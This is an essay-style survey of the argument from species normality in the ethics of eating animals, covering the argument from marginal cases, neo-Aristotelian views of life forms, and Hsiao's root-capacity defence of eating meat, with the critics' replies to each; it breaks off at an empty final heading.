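# The argument from species normality and the ethics of eating animals

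## The dispute over why animals may be eaten and humans may not

The argument from species normality is a position in moral philosophy about why humans may do to animals what they may not do to one another. People most often use it to defend eating meat. Someone who eats pork usually thinks it permissible to kill a pig for food but monstrous to kill a human for food. A common explanation is that humans can reason about right and wrong and pigs cannot. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock developed this explanation in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (1978). Steinbock argued that people do not treat animals differently merely because animals have fur and feathers, and that animals differ from humans in ways that could matter morally. Intelligence, on this view, is thought to matter because it is connected with moral responsibility.

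But some humans lack this power too. A three-week-old baby cannot weigh moral reasons, and some adults with profound intellectual disabilities never could and never will. Hardly anyone who offers the ordinary defence would accept raising these people for meat. So either something else must protect them, or the defence needs an addition, such as the species-normality reply that an individual's standing depends on what is normal for its kind. Julia Tanner (2009) argues in *The marginal cases argument* that anyone who kills and eats pigs and sheep, but never humans, must name a morally relevant difference or face the same charge of bigotry as a racist.

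### Moral status, agents and patients

A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car, which has no moral status.

A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A woman who finds a wallet and returns it because keeping it would be unfair is a moral agent, and had she kept it, the owner could have blamed her. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Parents who leave a newborn out in the cold wrong the baby, though the baby cannot yet wrong anybody. Most adults are both agents and patients. (Some writers use "patient" more narrowly. Tom Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, keeps it for those who lack the capacities that agency requires.)

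The ordinary defence of eating animals draws a conclusion about how moral agents may treat pigs from the fact that pigs are not moral agents themselves. That step needs an argument. Daniel Dombrowski (2022) points out in *Porphyry, the Argument from Species Overlap, and Rationality* that one can agree that moral agency requires rationality and still leave open what makes a being a moral patient, meaning one whose treatment matters morally. The philosopher Alastair Norcross bases his own objections on this gap.

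Philosophers outside the utilitarian tradition mostly treat moral status as a threshold with a range above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that a being below the threshold lacks the status even if it has a little of whatever confers it. Everyone above the threshold has the same status, however far above it they are, just as all the points inside a circle are equally inside. "Full moral status" is the status that people generally accord to adults without cognitive disabilities. This view fits the common belief that a brilliant person has no more rights than a slow one. But children acquire reasoning gradually, so anyone who rests status on reasoning has to explain why a small step across the threshold brings a full set of rights when much larger differences above it bring no more.

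### Three questions about animals

Arguments about eating meat tend to conflate three questions: whether animals matter morally, whether they matter less than humans, and whether people may make them suffer or kill them for food.

A few philosophers have held that animals do not count for their own sake, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* calls "indirect" theories. Immanuel Kant thought that duties concerning animals are really duties to humanity, and Peter Carruthers has argued that torturing a cat for fun is wrong because it shows an indifference to suffering that may affect how someone treats people. Robert Nozick questioned why cruelty to animals would spread to people. If hurting an animal is not wrong in itself, someone who clearly distinguishes animals from people has no reason to grow crueller to people. Many readers also find it strange to explain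 what is wrong with torturing a cat without mentioning what it does to the cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, an increasing number of philosophers hold that the differences between humans and animals do not justify denying animals moral consideration.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people take the middle view that animals' interests matter directly, but less than those of humans. On this view, it is wrong to hurt a pig for no reason, but human interests take priority when they conflict with the pig's.

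Philosophers have disagreed widely about how much suffering or killing this allows. In *A Utilitarian View*, an excerpt from his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham saw very good reason to let people eat whatever animals they like. People are better off for it, and the animals "are never the worse", since they do not dread the future as humans do and slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death. But he saw no reason at all to let people torment animals. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* (1975) did much to start the modern debate, draws a similar line. He thinks painless killing may be permissible if the animal has no conception of itself as existing into the future, has lived a good life, and is replaced by another animal that will also live a good life. He doubts that farmers could meet all these conditions and is certain that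 factory farms do not. Regan, by contrast, argues in an early essay that if humans have a natural right to live, so do animals, and that even painless slaughter violates it.

A person can believe that a pig counts for much less than a human and still object to how industrial farms raise pigs. Someone else can give equal weight to the pain of pigs and humans and have no objection to killing a pig painlessly.

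### The argument from marginal cases

Critics of the ordinary defence have a standard reply, the argument from marginal cases. They ask which faculty could draw the line where the meat-eater wants it, and present a dilemma:

1. To justify protecting every human and no animal, a faculty must be one that every human has and no animal has.
2. Any faculty that every human has, such as the capacity to feel pain, many animals have as well.
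3. Any faculty that no animal has, such as the capacity to reason morally, some humans lack.
4. So no faculty can justify protecting every human and no animal.

Steps 2 and 3, the two horns of the dilemma, make nearly the same factual claim. If no faculty belongs to all humans and only to humans, then any faculty basic enough to include all humans will also include some animals, and any demanding enough to exclude all animals will also exclude some humans. The defender's search is harder still because even the capacity to feel pain may not belong to every human. Infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of the brain, may never be conscious.

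Being human does fit the line exactly, but a person who relies on it no longer claims that moral reasoning makes the difference, and must explain why species should matter in itself. A defender can also deny step 3 by giving a different account of what it is to have a faculty, as those who appeal to species normality do.

Some critics of the ordinary defence prefer not to rely on the dilemma, because it rests on facts about who has which capacities. In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, François Jaquet offers a principle that requires no such facts. It holds that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. If moral reasoning is what matters, it could justify discriminating between those who reason morally and those who do not, but not between species, even if all humans and no other animals reasoned morally.

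Step 4 shows only that it is inconsistent to protect all humans and no animals and to give a faculty as the reason. It does not establish that pigs have any moral status. For that the critic needs another premise, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version of the argument that supplies one. If lacking the faculty justified denying moral status to animals, it would also justify denying moral status to the humans who lack it. It does not justify denying moral status to those humans, so it does not justify denying it to animals either.

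The added premise about humans determines how much the critic can conclude. Suppose someone grants only that it would be wrong to hurt a profoundly disabled man for a trivial reason. If there is no other relevant difference between the man and a pig, it is also wrong to hurt the pig for a trivial reason, which goes little further than what most meat-eaters already believe. If the person also believes it would be wrong to kill the man painlessly for food, then by the same reasoning it is wrong to kill the pig painlessly for food.

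Anyone willing to give up the premise about humans can consistently leave the treatment of animals unchanged. Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, a summary of a 2014 paper by the philosopher Oscar Horta, describes a choice between accepting the criterion and allowing people to treat the humans who fail it as they now treat animals, including using them for food, or rejecting the criterion and giving animals full consideration. Some philosophers have moved towards the first option. R. G. Frey, a utilitarian, denied that the life of a human with very severe cognitive impairments is equal in value to that of a normal adult. Regan replies that Frey confuses how well a life is going with the value of the individual living it, and that only the first varies. Singer, in *Speciesism and moral status* (2009), proposes replacing the belief in the equal value of human life with a graduated view that applies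 to humans and animals alike.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who base moral status on individual attributes accept that the present gap in treatment cannot be justified, and many argue that it is better to narrow it by raising standards for animals than by lowering them for disabled humans. Jeff McMahan, a prominent member of this group, says that beliefs about animals need more revision than beliefs about people with severe cognitive disabilities, but he thinks both need some. In his view, if we insist that killing an anencephalic infant is seriously wrong, we must say the same of killing an animal with no capacity for consciousness, which he finds unacceptable. The worry that the argument might lower the standing of some humans is therefore fair, since some philosophers do hold positions that would have this effect.

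In *A Moorean Argument for the Full Moral Status*, Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas hold that people with profound intellectual disabilities have equal status with other humans and a higher status than any animal. They admit that they have no fully satisfying theory of why, but they refuse to revise the view because they are more confident of it than of any argument against it. This is a respectable way to reason, and G. E. Moore used it against sceptics about the external world. But the view combines two convictions of unequal strength. Most people would refuse to give up the belief that disabled humans are the equals of other humans, whereas the claim that every human has a higher status than every animal is what the dispute is about. Even if both are true, they don't settle whether the taste of pork justifies how pigs are raised and killed.

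### History and name

The earliest version that Dombrowski knows of is in *On Abstinence*, a book-length letter by the philosopher Porphyry (c. 234–305) to Firmus Castricius, a friend who had gone back to eating meat. Porphyry's opponents were the Stoics, who held that justice extends only to rational beings. He observed that many humans "live from sense alone" and have no reason or intellect. He called it absurd to extend justice to these humans but not to the ox that ploughs and the dog that shares our food. Scholars disagree about whether Porphyry thought animals irrational, but Dombrowski notes that the argument works either way.

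Bentham wrote that a full-grown horse or dog is far more rational than an infant a day, a week or even a month old. He then set the comparison aside because he thought the capacity to suffer was what mattered.

Singer gave the argument its modern form in *Animal Liberation* and tied it to a principle of equal consideration, under which similar interests deserve equal weight no matter who has them. Regan reached stronger conclusions by starting from Kant's idea that some individuals are never mere resources for others. Kant limited that protection to moral agents, but Regan extended it to every "subject-of-a-life", meaning an individual with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own that matters to it. He included at least all mentally normal mammals aged one year or older.

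Many writers now prefer the name "argument from species overlap". Jesse Ehnert (2002) used it in a thesis, *The Argument from Species Overlap*, twelve years before Horta's paper argued for it. According to the Faunalytics summary, Horta objects that "marginal" might refer to unusual abilities, unusual genes or the lack of whatever faculty is under discussion, and that none of these makes a human being marginal. Dombrowski, who accepts either name, adds that infants and disabled people look marginal only to someone who has already adopted the Stoic test of rationality. The newer name also covers more than capacities. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* explains that some people defend treating animals differently by appealing to special relationships among humans instead. Humans differ in their relationships too, so a human whom nobody loves or depends on raises the same difficulty.

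### Which humans the debate concerns

Writers on the subject usually mention infants, people with advanced dementia and people with profound intellectual disabilities. Defenders of a faculty-based view can reply that most infants will come to reason, and that people with dementia once did and had wishes that may still bind others. The hardest case is therefore a human who has never been able to reason and never will be.

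The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for a disability, present from birth or early life, that limits or prevents the development of powers such as awareness of oneself over time or the ability to govern one's actions by reasoning. The term excludes people with mild or moderate disabilities, since few philosophers doubt that they have these powers. The definition is stipulative and leaves open whether any particular person fits it. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that anyone does. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually, so it is very likely that in some humans development stopped before the relevant powers appeared. Even if he is right, it is hard to identify such a person, because tests can miss the thinking of people who do not speak.

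Besides disputing the diagnosis, disability scholars object to the comparison with animals, which Licia Carlson and Kittay find unnecessary and offensive. Kittay and Sophia Wong argue that readers will apply these terms to actual people whatever a philosopher stipulates. Scientists use primates in painful and often lethal research, while humans who cannot consent have strict protections against harmful experiments. A theory that lowered the standing of these humans would put those protections in doubt. Kittay would say that no argument should talk people out of the conviction that such experiments on a disabled human are terribly wrong.

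These are good reasons to put the argument carefully and to distrust its levelling-down version. They are weaker objections to the version that raises the standing of animals, which depends on the same conviction about disabled humans that Kittay defends. If her factual doubt is right and every human past infancy has the faculty to some degree, step 3 of the dilemma is true only of infants, and the ordinary defence has much less to explain. But a defender who relies on this reply has to set a very low threshold for the faculty, and must then show that a pig falls below it.

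## The argument from species normality

A defender of eating meat does not have to lower the threshold until every human passes it. Another option is to keep a demanding faculty, such as moral reasoning, and reconsider what it takes to have one. A sleeping judge cannot weigh reasons, yet nobody thinks she loses the power to do so every night. The argument from species normality extends this thought to infants, and to people who will never reason because of an injury or disability. In its strongest form it runs:

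1. An individual has full moral status, which forbids killing it for food, if and only if it has the faculty. It need not be able to use the faculty.
2. An individual has the faculty if and only if it uses it, or using it is part of the normal life of its kind.
3. Moral reasoning is part of the normal life of human beings, so every human has the faculty.
4. Moral reasoning is not part of the normal life of pigs, and no pig does it, so no pig has the faculty.
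5. So every human has full moral status, and no pig does.

If the premises are true, step 3 of the marginal-cases dilemma is false, because the many humans who cannot reason morally still have the faculty to do so. The conclusion does not by itself justify eating pork, which requires a further premise about what people may do to beings without full moral status.

### How the argument developed

The political philosopher Stanley Benn gave an early version of the argument in a 1967 essay on equality, which Singer (1989) quotes at length in *All Animals Are Equal*. Benn thought most people would find something morally wrong with anyone who fed a hungry dog before a hungry baby. Humans take priority, he wrote, not because each of them is rational but "because rationality is the human norm". He considered it unfair to exploit the deficiency of a man whose severe intellectual disability leaves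 him short of that norm, just as it is unfair to steal from a blind man. He saw no such deficiency in a dog, since dogs normally cannot reason.

Carl Cohen, a philosopher who defended animal experiments, appealed to kinds, where Benn had appealed to norms. In *Justice at the Margins*, Bauer and Svolba quote Cohen's 2001 statement that the capacity for moral judgement "is not a test to be administered to human beings one by one". On his view, disabled people keep a moral nature that rats never had. Cohen added that humans live lives that will be, have been or remain essentially moral. That covers infants, people with dementia and most adults, but not someone who never could reason and never will, for whom Cohen can appeal only to kind.

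A New York court reasoned similarly in 2014, when it refused to grant a captive chimpanzee a right to freedom from unlawful detention. The judges held that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. They acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear them than others, but said that humans have the ability "collectively".

In 2004, the libertarian philosopher Tibor Machan drew an analogy with broken chairs, which are no good to sit on but are still chairs and not monkeys or palm trees. He explains the underlying theory of definition in *Revisiting Animal "Rights"* (2007). A definition of a living kind describes its healthy, mature members and is true only "for the most part", so a pheasant that loses its wings is still a pheasant. On this view, humans are likewise moral agents by definition, although some are asleep, in a coma or badly brain-damaged. The law can make special provision for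 them without moving them to another class.

The analogy supports less than Machan needed. A broken chair is still a chair, but nobody offers it to a guest, because we offer guests chairs to sit on. Machan had to show that the reason for respecting moral agents still applies to a human who cannot act as one, and classifying that human correctly does not show this. He was more cautious about the practical conclusion than many people who use his argument. He condemned the wanton infliction of suffering on animals, and thought people might have moral responsibilities towards animals that have no rights, as they might towards great works of art.

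Roderick Long, another philosopher, looked for the difference inside the individual. He compared a cow with a woman reduced to a cow's mental level and wrote: "There's something wrong with the human; there's nothing wrong with the cow." The woman has a "blank spot" where her moral agency should be, which somebody else can fill by acting as an agent on her behalf, while the cow has no such spot. This account fits a woman who once had plans and values, since a guardian can try to decide as she would have. If she never had any, the guardian can only look after her interests, which people can also do for a cow.

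The argument gets its name from David Graham, a critic who replied to Machan in March 2004. A blog post, *Carl Cohen and marginal cases* (2007), also applies the name to Cohen's argument. In *Putting Humans First?* (2006), Graham and Nobis object that infants are not abnormal, since every adult was once an infant. They also criticise Machan for holding that any human with the slightest consciousness is already a moral agent. They argue that a newborn makes no moral decisions, so calling her an agent makes the word meaningless. They are right about the word, but a defender can say instead that a newborn has the faculty for moral agency without yet being an agent.

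### Johnson's post of December 2005

Charles Johnson stated the argument more carefully than most of its supporters, though he thought people were ethically obliged to stop slaughtering cattle, pigs and chickens for food. *Freak intelligence, marginal cases, and the argument for ethical vegetarianism* (Johnson, 2005) was a guest post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog. In it, he complained about the quality of the arguments on his own side. Writers on applied ethics often remove anything philosophically controversial from an argument so that it will appeal to everybody. Johnson thought this left them with arguments that suited only a very narrow view of what the world contains.

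Johnson imagined a dispute between Quid, who wants Quo to give up meat, and Quo, who likes it. Quo says that humans have some distinctive mental capacity, which Johnson called "Morally Relevant Rationality" because it does not matter which one she picks. Quid replies with the marginal-cases dilemma. Johnson understood that the dilemma is attractive because a critic can use it against any capacity without examining the capacity or the reasons for thinking it matters.

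Quo avoids the problem by choosing a capacity that normal humans have and animals lack, and pointing out that every human is the kind of creature for whom it is normal. This is true even of a human in whom the capacity is undeveloped, frustrated or beyond repair, whereas a pig has no such capacity to develop or repair.

Johnson complained that vegetarians had been answering a cruder argument than Quo's. They took her to mean that a disabled human belongs to the same species as people who can reason, and they objected that this matters no more than sharing someone's name. Johnson thought her point was about a faculty that the disabled human herself has. He accepted James Rachels's view that a chimpanzee who learned to read should not be treated as if he couldn't, because an animal that uses a faculty must have it, but it doesn't follow that a human who fails to use a faculty lacks it.

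Although Johnson defended Quo up to this point, he did not endorse her eating meat. He thought the human faculty probably makes a large difference to moral standing, but doubted that the difference was large enough to justify slaughtering animals. To establish this, he argued, critics must examine the particular faculty and the account that links it to standing, then show that the difference is too small, or of the wrong sort, to justify the "incredible suffering" that the meat industry inflicts. The marginal-cases argument appeals to critics because it lets them skip this work. Johnson did not do the work either, so his post gives a reason to reject a popular argument against eating meat but no new argument to replace it.

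### Three readings of "normal"

What the argument amounts to depends on what "normal for the species" means.

On a statistical reading, a faculty is normal if most members of the species have it. Altmann (2016), in *Marginal Cases Versus Species Normality*, states the argument in this form, as an appeal to belonging to a species that "usually" has the relevant property, and rejects it as morally arbitrary. It is hard to see why percentages should matter. If an epidemic left most people unable to reason, a man who had been unable to reason since birth would lose his protection because other people had fallen ill.

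Singer's reply to Benn works well against this reading. He asks readers to imagine that two races differed in normal IQ, and to rewrite Benn's passage with "race" in place of "species" and "high IQ" in place of "rationality". The passage then becomes a defence of a rigid division between whites and blacks, even though their IQs overlap. Few people would accept that an individual's moral claims depend on the average IQ of his race.

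A relational reading holds that a disabled human shares in the standing of the people he belongs with. The New York judges' word "collectively" suggests something like this. Families and communities do create duties, so the idea has some merit, but it bases his protection on his ties to other humans instead of on what is normal for his species. The defender then has to explain why those ties matter so much. If the explanation is loyalty to our own kind, it would apply equally if humans were no better at moral reasoning than pigs.

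Johnson intended a teleological reading (from the Greek for "end" or "goal"), on which each individual human has the faculty and is supposed to be able to use it, even if it is undeveloped or damaged. Singer's substitution fails on this reading because a difference in average scores would not make two races different kinds of creature with different ways of living. The same low score therefore could not be a defect in a member of one race and healthy in a member of the other. But the defender must explain what "supposed to" means when no one intended humans to have this ability.

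### How the cat has four legs

Johnson began his explanation with the sentence "the domestic cat has four legs and a soft coat of fur". If a cat called Tibbles is shaved and maimed in an accident, nobody would correct a zoology book that contains this sentence, so it cannot mean that all cats have four legs and fur. Johnson argued that it does not mean that most cats do, either. If a mad scientist released a virus that made every cat lose its fur, it would still be true that the domestic cat has a soft coat, and all the cats would have something wrong with them.

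Johnson took this from *The Representation of Life* by the philosopher Michael Thompson, who calls such statements natural-historical judgements. His model for them is the narration of a nature film. The narrator says that the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs, while the camera shows one particular bobcat with three. The narrator is saying how bobcats live, rather than describing the one on screen or reporting a survey of bobcats.

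Such judgements support conclusions that statistics do not. *Are life forms real?* (Lockhart and Lott, 2024) uses the example that the nine-banded armadillo has four legs. If a particular armadillo has three, this judgement implies that it is missing one, while the statistic that most armadillos have four legs implies only that it is unusual. The norm may even describe a minority of the species. Eckert (2025) cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example that human beings have 32 teeth, which is false of a large proportion of living people.

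Thompson also argued that nobody can do without such judgements. To recognise something as alive, we have to see it as doing the things that living things do, such as digesting or reproducing. But what an organism is doing depends on what kind of organism it is. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but self-maintenance in a horse, and we could not tell which was happening by studying the dividing cell on its own, however closely. So we already need some idea of the kind, which Thompson calls a life form, to describe the individual. This is why Johnson could insist that Tibbles's injury is a fact about Tibbles and not a comparison with other cats.

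On the teleological reading, an infant who cannot weigh moral reasons has nothing wrong with her. Developing reason over several years is part of how humans live, and she is at an early stage. A sleeping adult has already developed the faculty but is not using it. A brain-injured adult may never use it again, and his condition counts as an injury because of the species norm. Johnson describes a healthy pig as "just living how the pig lives", even though it may be cleverer in some respects than the infant or the injured man.

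These descriptions seem accurate. A doctor would look for a cause if a human adult had the mental powers of a pig, whereas a vet would not look for one in the pig. But the defender still needs to show that this difference in health changes what others may do to the human and to the pig.

### Does biology support species norms?

A commenter on Johnson's post objected that talk of what a creature is supposed to be "conflicts wildly with a modern scientific worldview". He added that an attractive moral conclusion is no reason to revive such talk. Evolution has no goals. Members of a species vary, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common, but this doesn't make any variant the correct one.

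Tim Lewens develops the objection in *Species natures*. One problem he raises is underdetermination, meaning that it is unclear what makes one natural-historical judgement true and a competing one false. It seems easy to say that cats have four legs, but harder to say which behaviours belong to the human way of life, since humans keep promises and break them, and care for strangers and massacre them. If frequency doesn't decide this, something else must. Lewens draws another problem from psychological work on "folk essentialism", the tendency to think of each kind as having a hidden inner nature. If people think this way regardless of the facts, their confidence that there is a way cats are meant to be is poor evidence that there is one.

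Lewens suggests that we project life forms onto the world, though he does not deny that we need the idea of a life form to describe living things. This would be awkward for the argument from species normality, because a faculty that exists only in how other people think about the injured man is a strange basis for his right not to be killed.

Machan answered the Darwinian objection by pointing out that biologists explain a bird's beak or the colour of a rabbit's fur by what it does for the animal, and that anyone who calls an organism healthy assumes it has goals it can reach or fail to reach. This shows that biologists can legitimately talk about function. But they may mean only that a trait became common because it helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, which does not by itself set a standard for how the animal ought to be.

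Lockhart and Lott defend a more ambitious view, which they share with Thompson and the moral philosopher Philippa Foot. These neo-Aristotelians, who follow Aristotle in judging each living thing by the standard of its own kind, claim that biologists also rely on life forms. Someone who writes that the pancreas secretes enzymes that break down protein, fats and carbohydrates is describing how digestion goes when nothing interrupts it, not what the average pancreas does. The general need for life forms comes before observation, but particular claims about armadillos come from studying armadillos and can be mistaken.

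Foot's account also narrows the choice between competing judgements. The blue tit has a round blue patch on its head, but Foot thought this sets no standard unless the patch plays some part in the bird's life. For plants and animals, playing a part means contributing, directly or indirectly, to self-maintenance or reproduction. This test is easy to apply to roots and legs but harder to apply to moral reasoning, because a person can survive and have children while reasoning very badly about right and wrong. Neo-Aristotelians can respond by appealing to a different source of knowledge. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, argues against "an exaggerated empiricism" about how we know the human life form. According to Lockhart and Lott, he thinks we know it partly from the inside, as the creatures who live it.

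*Changing Our Nature* asks whether an ethics based on the human life form has to assume that the form never changes. Johnson allowed that a permanent change in the condition of all cats might amount to a change in the life form itself. If a permanent change left every later human unable to reason, the first generations would be impaired, and so would have full moral status. After enough generations, their descendants might count as healthy members of a new life form, and would then lack that status even though their lives were no different.

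Despite these difficulties, biology is not the argument's weakest point. Its defenders need to claim only that an inability to reason is an impairment in an adult human but not in a pig. Doctors and vets make such judgements every day, and Lewens's own proposal leaves room for them.

Another reader who was uneasy about Johnson's metaphysics suggested an argument that doesn't depend on it. The relevant faculties are unclear and hard to test for, so a sensible policy would be not to kill humans for small gains, in case they have them. This is good advice, but it protects disabled humans only while it is uncertain whether they have the faculties, and uncertainty about animal minds would protect some animals for the same reason.

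### From function to moral worth

Even if species norms are real, they have no moral significance by themselves, as Lockhart and Lott acknowledge. We can judge that a redwood's roots are diseased or that a monkey ought to have two legs without implying that anyone should do anything about it. A redwood is healthy or sick according to the norms of its kind, but neither condition gives it a claim on us. The first premise of the argument therefore needs support from outside biology.

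One attempt to supply it appeals to misfortune. Bauer and Svolba consider a human and a healthy mouse, neither of whom will ever be rational. We pity the human because she might have been rational, which a mouse could never have been. Perhaps people deprived of reason by misfortune should have the same rights as rational people. Bauer and Svolba find this intuitively appealing, but they see no reason why bad luck should confer moral status. Bad luck also doesn't make the human more sensitive to harm than an animal with similar capacities, so a painful experiment would harm both equally.

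Bauer and Svolba then test a stronger principle, that it is wrong to use someone in a way that morality would have forbidden if the misfortune had never occurred. Benn's remark about the blind man rests on a similar thought. But someone could fully admit the misfortune of humans who cannot reason and still propose to test drugs on them, calling it making the best of a tragedy. They argue that this proposal is abominable because we already believe that these people have rights. The blind man's case supports their argument. Stealing from him is wrong because the money is his, though his blindness makes the theft easier and meaner.

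The defender's best reply is that the human has full status because she is a rational creature, not because she is unfortunate. On this view, we pity her because she is a rational creature whose reason has failed to develop. This reply avoids the objection only by restating the first premise.

Neo-Aristotelians could instead appeal to the character of the person who acts. Foot thought that our judgements of the human will have the same structure as our judgements of roots and hearts. On her approach, someone who could cook and eat a disabled child would be a seriously defective human being. That seems true, but the judgement is about the cook. To use it to defend eating meat, one would have to show that a good human being can keep a sow in a narrow crate and feel no qualms, and the norms for pigs don't settle whether that is so.

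### Does "two arms are normal" prove too much?

The reader who raised the objection from science also asked whether Johnson was committed to saying that every human has two arms. Normal humans have two arms, just as they have moral reason. If being human is enough for the injured man to have moral reason, it should also be enough for a one-armed man to have two arms.

The neo-Aristotelian can reply that "the human being has two arms" implies only that a one-armed man is missing an arm, not that he has two. But this reply weakens the argument, because the same logic applies to the faculty of moral reasoning. "The human being reasons morally" implies that a man who cannot reason is missing something he should have. Johnson's second premise depends on the stronger conclusion that the man has the faculty in a damaged state, which Thompson's judgements do not establish.

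Another commenter illustrated the point with a promise to provide winter leggings for a dog. You would make four for a typical dog but two for a dog with two legs, however many legs he was supposed to have. The commenter was willing to believe that potentials that can be realised matter morally, but doubted that potentials that can't be realised do.

A defender can answer that the number of leggings depends on the dog's condition but the promise does not, so the two-legged dog has as good a claim to warm legs as any other. A woman who cannot follow politics may have no use for a vote, but she still has as strong a claim as anyone not to be killed. The same distinction answers an example from Graham and Nobis, who point out that normal humans are not serial killers and that nobody would treat Ted Bundy as though he were normal. Bundy's crimes changed what he deserved, but others could still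 wrong him. So the argument can survive these cases if the species norm determines only who has full status and leaves the details of treatment to the individual's condition. The defender then has to explain why the norm should determine status when it determines so little else.

What has gone wrong in the individual also matters. A man with a paralysed arm and a man born without an arm both fall short of the same norm, but only the first has an arm. The sleeper's faculty is clearly intact, and in most infants the brain is already developing towards it. Some brain-injured adults may resemble the man with the paralysed arm. An infant with anencephaly looks more like the man born without an arm, unless a being can have a root capacity, which belongs to it by nature even if the organ needed to exercise it never forms.

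## Root capacities and Hsiao's defence of eating meat

Timothy Hsiao's *In Defense of Eating Meat* (2015), an article in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics*, is the fullest academic attempt to justify eating meat by appeal to a faculty that some humans can never use. Johnson thought a meat-eater could credit every human with the faculty, but doubted that this would justify slaughter. Hsiao thinks it does, because he gives animals no moral status. He says every human has a "root capacity" for rational agency.

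Hsiao argues against what the philosopher James Rachels called the "basic argument" for vegetarianism. According to this argument, it is wrong to cause pain without a morally good reason, or to support practices that do. People can nourish themselves without meat, so nourishment is not a good enough reason to hurt animals. The argument relies on a belief about pain that nearly everyone already holds, and it does not require a theory of animal rights.

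For the sake of argument, Hsiao gives up the common defences that people need meat and that one shopper's choices change nothing. He also accepts that animals feel pain, and says the physiological and neurological evidence for it is overwhelming. He disagrees with vegetarians only in thinking that nourishment justifies causing animals pain even when people could eat something else.

### The four steps

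Hsiao's argument runs:

1. Moral welfare interests trump non-moral welfare interests.
2. Eating meat for nutrition is a moral welfare interest of humans.
3. An animal's interest in not feeling pain is a non-moral welfare interest.
4. So the human interest in eating meat for nutrition trumps the animal's interest in not feeling pain.

A welfare interest is an interest in something a being needs in order to do well. Hsiao calls it "moral" if the being belongs to the moral community, his name for everyone who has moral status. The word therefore tells us whose interest it is and nothing about how serious it is. A man's interest in his lunch is a moral interest, while a sow's interest in not being in agony is not. Nor does anyone have to weigh the lunch against the agony, since Hsiao holds that moral interests matter "categorically". (He still condemns cruelty to animals, but thinks that the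 people involved are the ones it harms morally.)

Step 2 is open to doubt. If beans would nourish the man equally well, he loses only a taste he enjoys by giving up pork. Hsiao replies that eating meat is one way of meeting a real need, so wanting to meet it that way is reason enough. But a hungry man with bread in his cupboard may not take his neighbour's loaf just because eating it is one way of meeting his need. Hsiao's reply is plausible only if the pig has no claim of its own, which makes the argument depend almost entirely on step 3.

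James Simpson argues in *In Defense of the Basic Argument for Vegetarianism* (2021) that Hsiao's argument is either circular or very probably unsound or invalid. The charge of circularity is fair if the four steps are taken alone, because anyone who accepts step 3 has already agreed that animals have no moral status. But Hsiao expects step 3 to be the controversial one and defends it separately.

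Hsiao also claims that his view has the advantage of letting people keep believing both that unjustified pain is wrong and that humans may use animals. But most people's belief about pain covers the pain of animals. Scott Hill (2020), in *Animals Deserve Moral Consideration*, points out that on the traditional view persons matter more than other beings, not that only persons matter. Machan, whom Hsiao lists among his predecessors, thought that all conscientious people are concerned about animal suffering. Hsiao therefore asks ordinary meat-eaters to give up more than he suggests.

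### What pain adds to harm

Hsiao begins his defence of step 3 by arguing that to harm something is to set back its welfare, and that people do this to things all the time without wronging them. A gardener who cuts a flower harms a plant, a dose of antibiotic harms millions of bacteria, and a malicious program harms a computer. So showing that pain harms an animal is not enough to show that the animal has moral status. In Hsiao's view, pain adds one more way for a life to go badly. He admits that pain seems to matter morally, but suggests that it may matter only in beings with some further feature, which we overlook because the pain is so vivid.

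This challenge is reasonable. Daniel Elbro (2024), in *Two approaches to grounding moral standing*, agrees that philosophers have focused on choosing the right property, such as sentience or personhood, and paid little attention to how it connects to moral standing.

Stijn Bruers (2015), in *In Defense of Eating Vegan*, tried to supply the connection. He argued that pain is something a being does not want, and that nothing would matter to anyone without wants. Hsiao (2015), in *A Carnivorous Rejoinder to Bruers and Erdös*, answered that many things matter to beings without wants, as water matters to a plant's well-being and a working compressor to an air conditioner's. Perhaps neither can consciously want anything, but he saw no reason to think that something must be wanted to matter.

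Stephen Puryear, in *Sentience, Rationality, and Moral Status* (2016), objects that this confuses mattering *for* something with mattering *to* it. A thing matters for a being if the being needs it to do well or to work properly. It matters to a being if the being values it or prefers to have it. The compressor matters for the air conditioner, which cannot cool a room without it, but nothing matters to an air conditioner. Water matters for a plant in the same sense. It matters both for and to a thirsty pig, who needs it and wants it.

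On Puryear's distinction, pain adds a bad experience, which a pig can have and a broken air conditioner cannot. Timothy Perrine's *Hsiao on the Moral Status of Animals* (2019) reaches a similar result by noting that the plants, bacteria and machines in Hsiao's examples are not conscious, which would explain why harming them wrongs nobody. A defender of animals can therefore agree that many harms don't matter morally and still hold that painful ones do.

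Perrine also denies that anyone has to derive the badness of pain from a theory of welfare. A fully kind and compassionate person who saw a chicken bleeding from a clipped beak would not be indifferent to it. This seems right, but Perrine then infers that we have obligations to a being from the claim that its pain would be bad. Hsiao can resist that inference, since he says that animal pain is bad but not morally bad. Puryear overstates the importance of experience when he says that we think poor functioning is bad only if it affects someone's pleasure or pain. If an illness left a woman as cheerful as before but unable to recognise her children, most people would think something bad had happened to her. But sentience can be enough for moral status even if other things also make a life go well or badly.

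Bruers added that anyone who denies that wants matter morally undermines his own position, since he presumably thinks that his own wants matter. Hsiao replied that his wants matter because he is a rational agent, not because they are wants. That is consistent, but it is hard to believe about babies. People pick up a screaming newborn because she is in pain, and hardly anybody thinks that her pain matters only because she is connected with rational agency. Hsiao has to say that it does, so he must use the root capacity to explain why it is wrong to hurt her as well as why it is wrong to kill her.

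### Who belongs to the moral community?

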